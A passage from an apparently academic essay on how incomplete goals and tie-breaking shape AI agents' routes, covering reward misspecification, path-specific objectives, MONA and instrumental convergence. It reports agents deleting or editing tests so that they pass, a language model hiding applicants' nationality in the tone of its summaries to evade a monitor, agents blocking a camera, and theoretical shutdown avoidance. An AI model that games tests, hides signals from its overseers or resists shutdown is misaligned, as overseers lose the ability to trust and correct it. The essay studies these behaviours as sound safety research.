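When the search program returns right-then-down, the trigger is the command to run it on this map with this goal. The structuring cause is the programmer's decision to list right before down. The programmer may have had no reason for that order, just as the garage door's owner may have meant the wiring as a joke, but the decision still explains why the program returns this route rather than another.

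In a trained system, no one makes the connections by hand. Lockery and Stich describe how Dretske applied the distinction between triggering and structuring causes to a rat in a cage with a lever. At first, a light in the cage produces an internal state in the rat that doesn't lead it to press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food, and after enough rewards the internal state starts to cause presses. The light triggers each press, while the history of rewards explains why the internal state leads to that movement rather than another. In a neural network, training would be the structuring cause, and the activations during a particular run would be the triggering causes.

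*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that critics found Dretske's answer too general because it explained why a type of mental state causes one type of movement rather than another. They wanted to know how the state's content contributes to each single movement. An answer about types is right for a developer who wants to know why an agent regularly deletes tests. It is not enough to explain a single run of a randomised agent, because the coin-tossing agent has the same structure whether it goes right or down, and only the toss distinguishes the two runs.

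### Picking, and sticking to what one has picked

People constantly face options they have no preference between, and they seldom get stuck. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called it *picking* when a person is indifferent between the options and takes one anyway, like a shopper in front of identical cans of soup. They defined *choosing* as selecting an option because one prefers it to the others, a definition Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch or a brute desire, and from using a lottery such as a coin toss.

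How regularly an agent takes the same option is weak evidence of whether it is picking. Zhong and colleagues observed that the Claude models tended to edit the tests, which could reflect a preference for that shortcut over the others. But a shopper who always takes the nearest can behaves just as regularly and prefers none of them. It is more informative to see what the agent does when another option has a slight advantage. If the can behind the nearest one costs a penny less, a shopper who was merely picking and who notices the price should switch.

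The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that reasons usually don't single out one option, and not only because of ties. Many options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. A small improvement to one of two tied options makes it the better one, but may not if the options are incommensurable. On the grid, the discounted return is a single number, so any two routes are either equally good or one is better. A developer who wants a repair that is both quick and easy to maintain may face incommensurable options.

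Bridges reconstructs how Raz got from this to a view about action. If a complete explanation must show why someone did one thing rather than another, and their reasons don't show it, then something else must. Raz assigned that role to the will. On his view, the will plays a part in action separate from reason's and picks among the acceptable options as the person feels inclined. Bridges agrees that reasons usually leave several options open but thinks there is no gap in the explanation for the will to fill. Bridges once baked a neighbour a cake to thank him for a kindness, knowing that a bottle of wine would have done as well. The wish to show appreciation was a reason for baking that particular cake, and it needed nothing else to count as one.

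Bridges's view seems right as an account of what makes an action reasonable, since an agent isn't irrational for having no reason against the wine. It is less useful for predicting what a planner will do. A deterministic program always has some further feature that led it to A rather than B, and the people who run it can look for that feature even though it wasn't part of the program's reason for acting.

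An agent's pick can itself explain what it does next. The philosopher Michael Bratman discussed this in *Davidson's Theory of Intention* (1985) and *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). In one of his examples, a person can stop at either of two bookshops after work, but not both, and finds them equally attractive. The decision stays open until the person forms an intention to go to one of them. The person can then work out how to get there, arrange other errands around it and stop thinking about the other shop. Bratman argued that people have good reason not to reconsider such intentions constantly, because they have limited time for deliberation and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

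On the grid, an agent that commits in this way behaves differently from one that doesn't, even if both have the same goal and take only shortest routes. An agent that picks one of the 70 shortest routes at the start, each with equal probability, and keeps to it takes the top-row route with probability 1/70, or about 1.4%. An agent that tosses a coin at every open choice takes that route with probability 1/16, or about 6.3%. When the committed agent follows the top row, its plan explains why it moves right a second time, since a move down would have served the goal equally well. Likewise, a coding agent that has started to rewrite a test may carry on because the rewrite is half done, even if a repair would have been just as good at the beginning.

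### Asking a planner "why not the other plan?"

In *Explainable Planning* (2017), Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni proposed a way for a program to answer the contrastive question of why a planner chose one action rather than another. The program puts the user's alternative into the plan and plans again around it. This may show that no valid plan contains the alternative, or that the resulting plan is no better than the original. Benjamin Krarup and colleagues developed the method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions* (2021). Their system translates the user's question into a constraint on the planning problem, such as requiring a certain action to occur or to come before another. The planner solves the constrained problem, and the user compares the new plan with the old one and can then ask another question.

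The method gives a good answer if a user asks why the plan for the empty grid never moves left. When the planner has to include a move left, it returns a ten-move plan, two moves longer than the original. If the user asks why the plan goes right first rather than down, the constrained planner returns a plan that goes down first and also takes eight moves, which shows that the original plan was no worse. But if the planner had originally gone down first, the same comparison would have justified that plan equally well.

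The comparison can also suggest a reason that had no effect on the choice. The search program doesn't count turns, but a user who asks why it went right and then down instead of taking the staircase may conclude that it avoids them, because both routes take eight moves and the first has one turn while the second has seven. If someone puts an obstacle in the top right corner, the program goes three squares right, one down, one right and three down, which makes three turns. A program that avoided turns would have gone down and then right, a route that is still available and has only one turn.

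This mistake confuses two kinds of reason that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes: *normative* reasons, which favour or justify an action, and *explanatory* reasons, which explain it whether or not they justify it. Having fewer turns could be a normative reason for the route, but the explanatory reason is the order of the action list. Forcing the planner to take the alternative shows the merits of the two plans, but a merit explains the planner's choice only if the planner was sensitive to it. Davidson likewise distinguishes having a reason from acting on it.

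The method has the same limit with a coding agent. If a developer makes the test files read-only and the agent then repairs the program, the developer learns that the agent could repair it, but not why it deleted the test earlier, when both options were open. To explain a choice between tied plans, an experimenter has to change something about the planner while leaving both plans available. This is easy with the search program, because the experimenter can reverse its list of actions.

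## What happens to the things a goal does not mention

A goal can influence, or even determine, things it doesn't mention. For example, "Get the tests to pass" mentions neither the contents of the test files nor the names of the program's variables. An agent can get closer to a clean test run by deleting a failing test, so the goal gives it a reason to change the test files. Renaming variables doesn't help the tests pass, so something other than the goal must explain which names the agent uses.

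The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned of this danger in *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to Edge.org. He considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable, as King Midas did when he got exactly what he had asked for. Russell makes the same claim about omitted elements of human values in a set of slides, again with the word "often".

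### When an unmentioned variable goes to an extreme

Suppose a delivery robot divides its effort between speed, *v*, and care, *c*. Neither can be negative, and together they can total at most 10:

*v* + *c* ≤ 10

The robot's reward is *v*. It can always increase its reward by moving effort from care to speed, so the best division is *v* = 10 and *c* = 0. The reward does not include care, but together with the limit it makes this the only optimal division.

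Suppose the robot also has a light that can glow in any of eight colours and uses the same power for each. The reward doesn't mention the colour either, but here all eight choices tie for best, which leaves three bits of the choice undetermined. A selection rule, such as the factory setting, determines the colour, and there is no reason to expect an extreme colour.

Care goes to 0 only because it competes with speed. If the motor can't use more than 6 units, the robot can put any amount of the remaining 4 into care without losing reward. And if a careless robot drops parcels and has to go back for them, some care makes it faster overall. Reward then rises with care, up to the point where a little more would take as much time as it saves. To predict what will happen to an unmentioned variable, an observer has to know how it affects the rewarded ones, which depends on the environment and not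 on the wording of the goal.

The form of the goal also matters. If the robot only has to reach a speed of 6, it can succeed with any amount of care from 0 to 4. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* similarly considers Russell's claim likely when an agent pushes some variable to an unusual value, but less obvious when the variables need only take plausible values. The essay adds that an agent can also be dangerous when it tries to make a result less variable. If the robot's speed fluctuates and its goal is to maximise the probability of staying above 6, it has a reason to aim well above 6, which takes effort away from care.

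*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. Uncertainty can make an agent more careful, but only about things that might affect its reward. A robot that suspects a collision would slow it down has a reason to be careful. If it is uncertain only about how much pedestrians mind a near miss, that uncertainty gives it no reason to slow down, because their feelings don't affect its reward.

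### Conditions for a guaranteed loss

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete goal is certain to do harm. They describe the world by *L* attributes, each a number that people would like to be higher. A constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, so raising any one of them leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. People give the robot a *proxy*, a stand-in for what they want, which rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or, if nothing limits it, rises without end.

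If this process settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its floor. If an ignored attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not even be bad. A guaranteed loss requires two further conditions. First, however low a level we choose, the possible states that are at least that good must form a *compact* set, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit inside it. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough that things become worse than the chosen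 level before it reaches its minimum. Under these conditions, people end up below the chosen level whichever incomplete proxy they wrote and whichever optimisation method the robot uses.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra value people get from a little more of it, divided by the room the increase uses up. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to 0 as the attribute grows. This result assumes that value and constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that more of an attribute always uses up at least some minimum amount of room.

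Diminishing returns also explain why the harm can come late. Suppose people value the delivery robot's work at √*v* + √*c*, and it starts with speed 2 and care 8. As the robot moves effort into speed, the value of its work rises from about 4.24 to 4.47 at an even split, falls back to 4.24 when speed reaches 8, and ends at 3.16 when care reaches 0. Someone who stopped watching halfway would conclude that the reward was working well. The loss is limited in this example because care can't fall below 0.

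Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example about recommending content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of their four values can add up to at most 100. If no value can fall below 0, the highest possible total is 20, with each value at 5. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement would set those two to about 7.1 each and the others to 0, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, and every other choice of two attributes also eventually led to a loss.

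The theorem supports Russell's claim for a world in which all the things people value compete for the same resources. The model's constraint assumes this competition, so the theorem doesn't show how common it is. The model doesn't include variables like the colour of the robot's light. The theorem also concerns a robot that pursues its proxy to the limit, and an agent that stops earlier may do no harm or even some good.

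People can avoid the loss in the model if the robot keeps every ignored attribute at its starting value, because then any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is hard in practice, since the ignored attributes may be numerous and unknown. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy. With the delivery robot, a little more speed is at first worth about twice as much as a little more care, so people can safely reward speed until the split is even and then stop the robot. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources. A robot that gives up a lot of care for a tiny gain in speed does harm immediately, and in that worst case the safest choice is not to start it.

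### Why people leave things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that designers leave things out because they can't list everything that matters. In a 2024 AAAI paper, Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan offered another explanation, that people misstate their goals because they wrongly predict how the agent will pursue them. A person who expects the agent to take a harmless route has no reason to forbid the harmful ones, and may not think of them.

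The grid shows how this can happen to someone who knows exactly what they want. Suppose a person wants the agent to collect a parcel at the centre on its way to the bottom right corner, and believes that a wall fills the diagonal except for a gap at the centre. If they were right, the centre would be a landmark, which every route must pass through, and "go to the bottom right corner" would be a complete instruction. If the wall isn't there, only 36 of the 70 shortest routes pass through the centre. An agent that picks one of the 70 at random misses the parcel 49% of the time, and one that tosses a coin wherever both moves help misses it 62.5% of the time.

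The developer who asks for passing tests may have made the same kind of mistake. If they believe that the agent can't or won't edit the test files, they expect the tests to pass only because the program has been repaired. If the agent were as they imagine, the goal they state would lead to the outcome they intend. To find the error, they have to learn more about what the agent can and will do. Thinking harder about what they want won't help, because they already know that they want a working program. The same stated goal can therefore be adequate for one agent and inadequate for another.

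### Rewarding a step for its own sake

If the goal doesn't determine the right route, a designer can try to specify it by rewarding the agent for a step it should take, but this can make the agent stop at that step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which an intermediate step leads to a final goal with a large reward *M*. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in a state with little reward. If the designer also gives a reward of *M*/20 for being at the intermediate step, an agent that stays there gets *M*/20 per move. If each trip to the final goal takes 1,000 moves, the final goal's reward averages only about *M*/1,000 per move, so an agent that maximises its average reward never completes a trip.

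A potential-based reward would avoid this problem, but it doesn't change which routes are optimal, so it can't rule out an unwanted one. To do that, the designer has to change the objective in some other way.

### Counting only the effects along permitted paths

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change which effects of an action count towards the agent's score. They designed the method for parts of the world they call *delicate*, where it is hard to say which states would be good and an agent can easily do harm by deliberately interfering. One example is a person's political beliefs, which a company might not want its recommendation system to influence at all, even towards views that its designers share.

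The designer first draws a causal diagram, with arrows from the agent's action to the parts of the world it affects, and from those parts to the reward. If a path leads from the action through the delicate variable to the reward, the agent has what the paper calls an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning it could gain by controlling that variable. The designer aims to train the agent as if this path did not exist, though it still exists in the real environment.

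For this, the designer chooses a baseline action, *b*, and estimates what value the delicate variable *Z* would have if the agent took it. Write this value as *Z*(*b*). The training program then scores every other action as if *Z* had kept its baseline value. If *R*(*a*, *z*) is the reward for action *a* when the delicate variable has the value *z*, the ordinary effect of an action and its effect along the permitted paths are

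ordinary effect = *R*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)) − *R*(*b*, *Z*(*b*))

permitted effect = *R*(*a*, *Z*(*b*)) − *R*(*b*, *Z*(*b*))

The only difference is that *Z*(*b*) replaces *Z*(*a*) in the first term, so the agent gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing *Z*.

In the paper's example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short route, beside a river. The agent can push the person into the river to get past. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the long route can serve as the baseline because it leaves the person where they are.

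| Plan | Reward in fact | Reward with the person held on the path | Ordinary effect | Permitted effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 | 9 | −1 |

An ordinary agent barges, because that plan earns 10. An agent that maximises the permitted effect takes the long way, because its calculation treats the short way as blocked whatever the agent has done to the person. The designer could get the same result here with a large enough penalty for barging. But to set penalties, the designer must know which changes are bad and how bad they are, and people find this hard to say about delicate variables. The path-specific method only requires the designer to identify the variable and estimate how it would have behaved.

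Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make that estimate. The designer can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its current value. Simulating a trusted policy is the most principled option, but it requires a good model of the whole system. Except for effects within a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the score, because it combines what happens after one action with the value the delicate variable would have had after another. The designer has to make further assumptions, which are easiest to justify in a simulator.

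### Means and by-products

The path-specific method relies on distinguishing what an agent does as a means from what it causes as a by-product. The agent that barges the person into the river moves them to open the path. An agent that bumps into someone while hurrying along the long way also moves them, but gains nothing by it. We can tell the two apart by asking whether the agent's plan would still have worked if the person had stayed where they were. Farquhar and colleagues treat an agent as influencing a variable intentionally if it has an incentive to control the variable and does influence it. They take this notion from 2018 work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. With it, we can call an effect intended without knowing how the agent works inside.

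When a coding agent deletes a failing test to get a clean run, the deletion is a means. If the test was also the only record of how the program should handle some unusual input, the loss of that record is a by-product, because the agent would have got its clean run even if someone had kept a copy. A designer who treats the test files as delicate can score the finished program against the original tests, so that deleting a test gains the agent nothing. The agent can still raise its score by writing code that recognises the test inputs, because the program is a permitted path to the score.

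Removing the incentive to delete tests also doesn't stop the agent from deleting them by accident. It might clear out a folder that contains them, and the path-specific objective gives it no more reason to avoid this than to do it. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm. They contrast the method with a website that makes users type a phrase before deleting a project, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete it.

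For example, a simulated recommendation system matched 10 types of user with 10 types of article, and users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. An ordinary system could gain by making people's tastes more predictable. When Farquhar and colleagues treated these tastes as delicate, the tastes drifted less, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. Some drift remained, since even a system that chose articles at random changed users' tastes somewhat. An accurate system changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topics.

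In the barging example, the agent also had a 10% chance of making a random move at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short way, because the person was no longer on the path. Its average reward was 1.43, compared with 1 for an agent that never moved at random. Farquhar and colleagues consider it desirable in many cases for an agent to adapt to changes that it had no incentive to cause. But the reward does not include the person's welfare, so this flexibility does nothing to help the person in the river.

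The method does not help with the delivery robot. The robot's division of effort affects both speed and care, but only speed affects the reward. Lowering care is therefore a by-product of spending all effort on speed, not a means to a higher reward. If the designer declares care delicate, there is no path from care to the reward to remove, and the robot still sets care to 0. An unmentioned variable can thus go to an extreme even when the agent has no incentive to control it. Keeping care constant, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest, would protect it.

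### Rewarding steps that look useful in advance

Path-specific objectives require the designer to know which variable to protect. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that doesn't require this knowledge. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through several undesired steps, at least two of which achieve nothing without each other.

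Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for whatever happens later. If a strange first move turns out to make a high reward possible ten moves on, training makes that move more likely, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. MONA removes this connection, which has the same effect as setting the discount γ to 0. On its own, this would produce an agent trained only for immediate results. An overseer therefore judges how useful each step looks for the rest of the task and adds this judgement to the reward:

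ordinary training maximises: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA maximises: reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step either looks good to the overseer at the time or earns an immediate reward, so the overseer's expectations about the route become part of the objective. The approval must not depend on what happens after the step, because training would then indirectly reward later results again.

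Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write 10 tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example with the same expected output for every input, and then programs that passed them without solving the task. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced better programs, despite a lower measured reward. The comparison used ten training runs for each method. The experimenters had initially told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they suspect that this affected what it learned.

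In the other language-model task, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The experimenters constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the applicant was Welsh and "very little disposable income" when she was English. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The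 MONA model's performance stayed about the same, and it scored roughly as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

In one run of this experiment, the experimenters reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality openly. The ordinary model still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think this was because the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, so it seldom tried the open route. If they are right, the model's prior habit determined its route even though the reward favoured a different one.

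The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The task ended when the camera detected a box going in, so the designers intended the agent to push in one box and earn one point. An agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Agents trained to look only one step ahead, with accurate approval, did what the designers intended. When the experimenters made rewards count over more future steps, the agents began to block the camera. With less accurate approval, agents had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even then, agents performed well under some settings without blocking the camera.

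MONA fails if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, the experimenters tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model went back to hiding the nationality in the summary's tone, because this improved the copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve summaries that contained it.

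MONA also does not prevent undesired behaviour that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognised the test inputs. It can also be rewarded for making a step look better to the overseer than it is. MONA removes only the incentive that training would otherwise provide for multi-step tricks, so a model may still use them for some other reason.

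MONA also reduces performance, because an overseer won't approve of a good plan that nobody understands. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, since no human overseer could have seen beforehand why it was useful. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead, and proposed MONA mainly for future agents whose plans people can no longer check.

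## Do most goals favour the same steps?

The designers in the delivery and programming examples knew which reward they had written, even if they had left something out. People who study a trained system may not know its goal, because the learned objective can differ from the stated one. They then can't work out the optimal set, but they might still predict part of the route if most of the system's possible goals favour the same steps. When many goals share a landmark, passing it is weak evidence of any one of them, but an observer can expect an agent to pass it without knowing the agent's goal.

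In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the *instrumental convergence* thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's list consists of survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that calculates digits of pi and one that makes paperclips could both benefit from more money, and neither could continue its work if somebody switched it off. The thesis is about steps that help with many different goals, so it differs from the claim that most successful plans for a single hard goal are dangerous.

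### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that resources, technology and the rest would be useful to an agent with almost any goal, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because pursuing something takes time and resources and may fail. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to make it, because the money isn't worth the time it would take. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own mind first would only delay the delivery.

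Some people reply that a very capable agent could get these things so easily that it would hardly have to weigh the drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing. Any agent in a hurry wants to avoid delay, and a more capable agent may need less time to gain the same resources. But it would still deliver the milk later than if it had gone straight to the shop.

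Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the two claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad's third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue useful things such as power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Arguments that AI systems are likely to take over need this third claim, and showing that power is useful doesn't establish it.

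It is not obvious what "useful" means here. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Raising the probability of success is one candidate, and most formal work on the thesis uses something close to it.

### Counting the options

Suppose an agent has to go left or right and can't come back. Left leads to a single outcome, *a*. Right leads to a junction where the agent can choose *b*, *c* or *d*. The agent cares only about the final outcome, and an observer who doesn't know its goal treats the values of the four outcomes as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right with probability 3/4. With *n* outcomes on the right, the probability would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

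If the agent in this example most wants *c*, it goes right because that leads to *c*, and it would do the same if *b* and *d* didn't exist. It doesn't need to care about keeping its options open. The observer counts the options only because they don't know which outcome the agent wants.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved general results of this kind for problems with finitely many states and actions. They avoid choosing a distribution of values by taking any assignment of rewards to states and considering every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. An action *tends to be optimal* compared with another if at least as many of these shuffles favour it as favour the other. In the example, four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value goes to *a* in 6 of them and to an outcome on the right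 in the other 18.

The proof pairs up the shuffles. If *a* has the highest value, swapping the values of *a* and *b* gives an assignment in which *b* has the highest value. Each assignment that favours left is therefore paired with its own assignment that favours right. Some assignments that favour right, such as those in which *c* is best, are left unpaired, so more assignments favour right than left. In general, this argument works if the right-hand region contains a copy of the left-hand one, meaning that a suitable swap of states turns everything the agent can do on the left into something it can do on the right. The agent must also be unable to reach either region except by making this choice.

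If the agent discounts later rewards, the copy has to match in timing as well, and few environments are that regular. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. That average depends on where the agent ends up for good, and more rewards favour regions with more places to stay. Designers often model shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most shuffles make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most shuffles favour staying alive over dying immediately, although few of these rewards resemble the game's actual score.

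Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as roughly the best return available from it, averaged over the rewards the agent might have. If each outcome's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, outcome *a* is worth 1/2 on average, while the junction is worth 3/4, because the agent can take the best of three outcomes. The action that is best under most rewards often also leads to more power. But Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour under most rewards.

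The second theorem concerns where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. A robot that maximises its average reward will tend not to stay in the centre of a room for ever, but it may well pass through the centre on its way elsewhere. On the empty grid, every move can be undone, so the agent can still reach every square whether it first moves right or down. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal therefore can't use the theorem to predict which way it will go first.

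### From shuffled rewards to trained systems

The theorems describe optimal policies and don't model training. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to apply to learned policies too, but they don't prove this. They also acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to write a good reward.

Thorstad illustrates why this matters with the choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbery at −100. Swapping the two values would favour robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have had those values. If blackmail and murder are also options, far more ways of shuffling the values among the options favour a crime, but Thorstad is hardly more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI system with a reason to accept shutdown doesn't necessarily have that reason by luck. Its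 training may have made it likely to have that reason, even if most shuffles of its values would have made it resist.

The observer therefore needs to know which objectives training tends to produce, and counting the possible objectives doesn't show this. A comment on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, goes further and argues that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how often the actual training procedure would produce them. But training might favour objectives that make power useful, so this objection removes a reason to expect power-seeking without giving a reason to rule it out.

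### What random desires make more likely

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and asks what instrumental rationality alone would lead it to do. The outcomes in Gallow's model are complete histories of the world, including the agent's own actions, so the agent can care about the route as well as the result. An observer expects the agent to value every history the same on average, considers values equally far above and below that average equally likely, and treats the values of different histories as independent.

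On these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, but biases can appear when it has at least three. If values are normally distributed, the agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose that one option leads to a known outcome, and each of the other two is a coin toss between two outcomes, with all five outcomes different. A coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averages are less often extreme. The certain option is therefore the best of the three about 37% of the time, compared with 32% for each coin toss, and it is also more often the worst.

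Gallow finds a second bias, towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and the agent's values for them are independent, it waits on the first day with probability 90%, because the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite. A third bias is towards keeping the agent's present desires.

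However, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources. In one example, the agent can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. The effects of cognitive enhancement may be hard to predict, in which case the bias against chance makes the agent less likely to choose it. Even getting rid of people might reduce the agent's later choices, because other agents often force decisions on it.

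An observer also can't use any of these biases to rule out an option. Gallow proves that, in a single decision with *n* options, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. With three options, this minimum is 25%.

In comments on the draft, one reader imagined an agent that could either make small changes to the world or improve its technology first and then make larger ones. The reader expected most random goals to favour improving the technology first. Gallow replied that more plans may start with a gain in power, but such plans may also leave more to chance, and admitted having no idea which effect would be larger. The reader then objected that even odds between two complete plans don't mean even odds between first steps. An agent may be just as likely to prefer a particular plan of a million small changes as a particular plan that improves technology and then makes 999,999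 larger changes, even if almost all the best plans start with the improvement. The worked case supports this, since "right, then *b*" beats "left" only half the time, but the best plan starts with "right" three quarters of the time.

### Fixing a plan or choosing afresh

Gallow's results cover two ways of making a series of decisions. A *resolute* agent chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it. A *sophisticated* agent chooses again at each step, taking into account what it expects to choose later. Both tend to wait for a later prize, the resolute agent because nearly all the available plans involve waiting, and the sophisticated agent because it compares the first prize with the best of all the others.

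In the prize game both agents end up with the same prize, but in other cases they take different routes despite having the same goal. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and will later have the chance to give one away. A perfect predictor of its choices has already awarded it 100 paperclips if the prediction was that it would give one away, and none otherwise. The agent will learn the prediction before it decides, unless it gives up 90 paperclips now to avoid learning it.

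Both agents in this example judge an action by how glad they would be to learn they had done it. The resolute agent plans to give one paperclip away, does so even after it learns the prediction, and ends up with 99. The sophisticated agent foresees that giving a paperclip away will look like a loss once it knows the prediction. It therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it, then gives one away and ends up with 9. An observer needs to know how each agent makes decisions, as well as what it wants, to predict its route.

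### When outcomes resemble one another

Several readers of Gallow's draft objected to the assumption that values are independent, because an agent will probably value similar outcomes similarly. In the worked case, suppose that *b*, *c* and *d* are the same room with a lamp in three different colours. If the agent doesn't care about the colour, right is effectively one option, and the probability that it is best drops from 3/4 to 1/2. If the values are normally distributed and those of the three rooms have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the probability is about 61%.

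The count also depends on how much detail the model includes. If it distinguished between *a* with the lights on and *a* with the lights off, and treated their values as independent, right would be best with probability 3/5 instead of 3/4, even though the agent and the rooms would be the same.

Thorstad poses a dilemma for Turner and colleagues by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in which it does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most shuffles favour entering it. Either agents would go there, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless, or agents would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states on each side is no longer a good guide to what an agent will do.

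The second answer seems right, but it doesn't remove every reason to expect convergence. An agent that stays active could bring about outcomes that differ far more than two ways of counting sheep. Similarity can even strengthen the case for gaining power. In the example of the small and large changes, the reader proposed drawing values from a distribution in which nearby states have similar values. Small changes then lead only to states worth about the same as the starting state, while large ones can reach much better states. The case for convergence therefore depends on how much the available outcomes differ in value, which an observer can't judge without assuming something about the agent's goals.

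### Power as a wider range of outcomes

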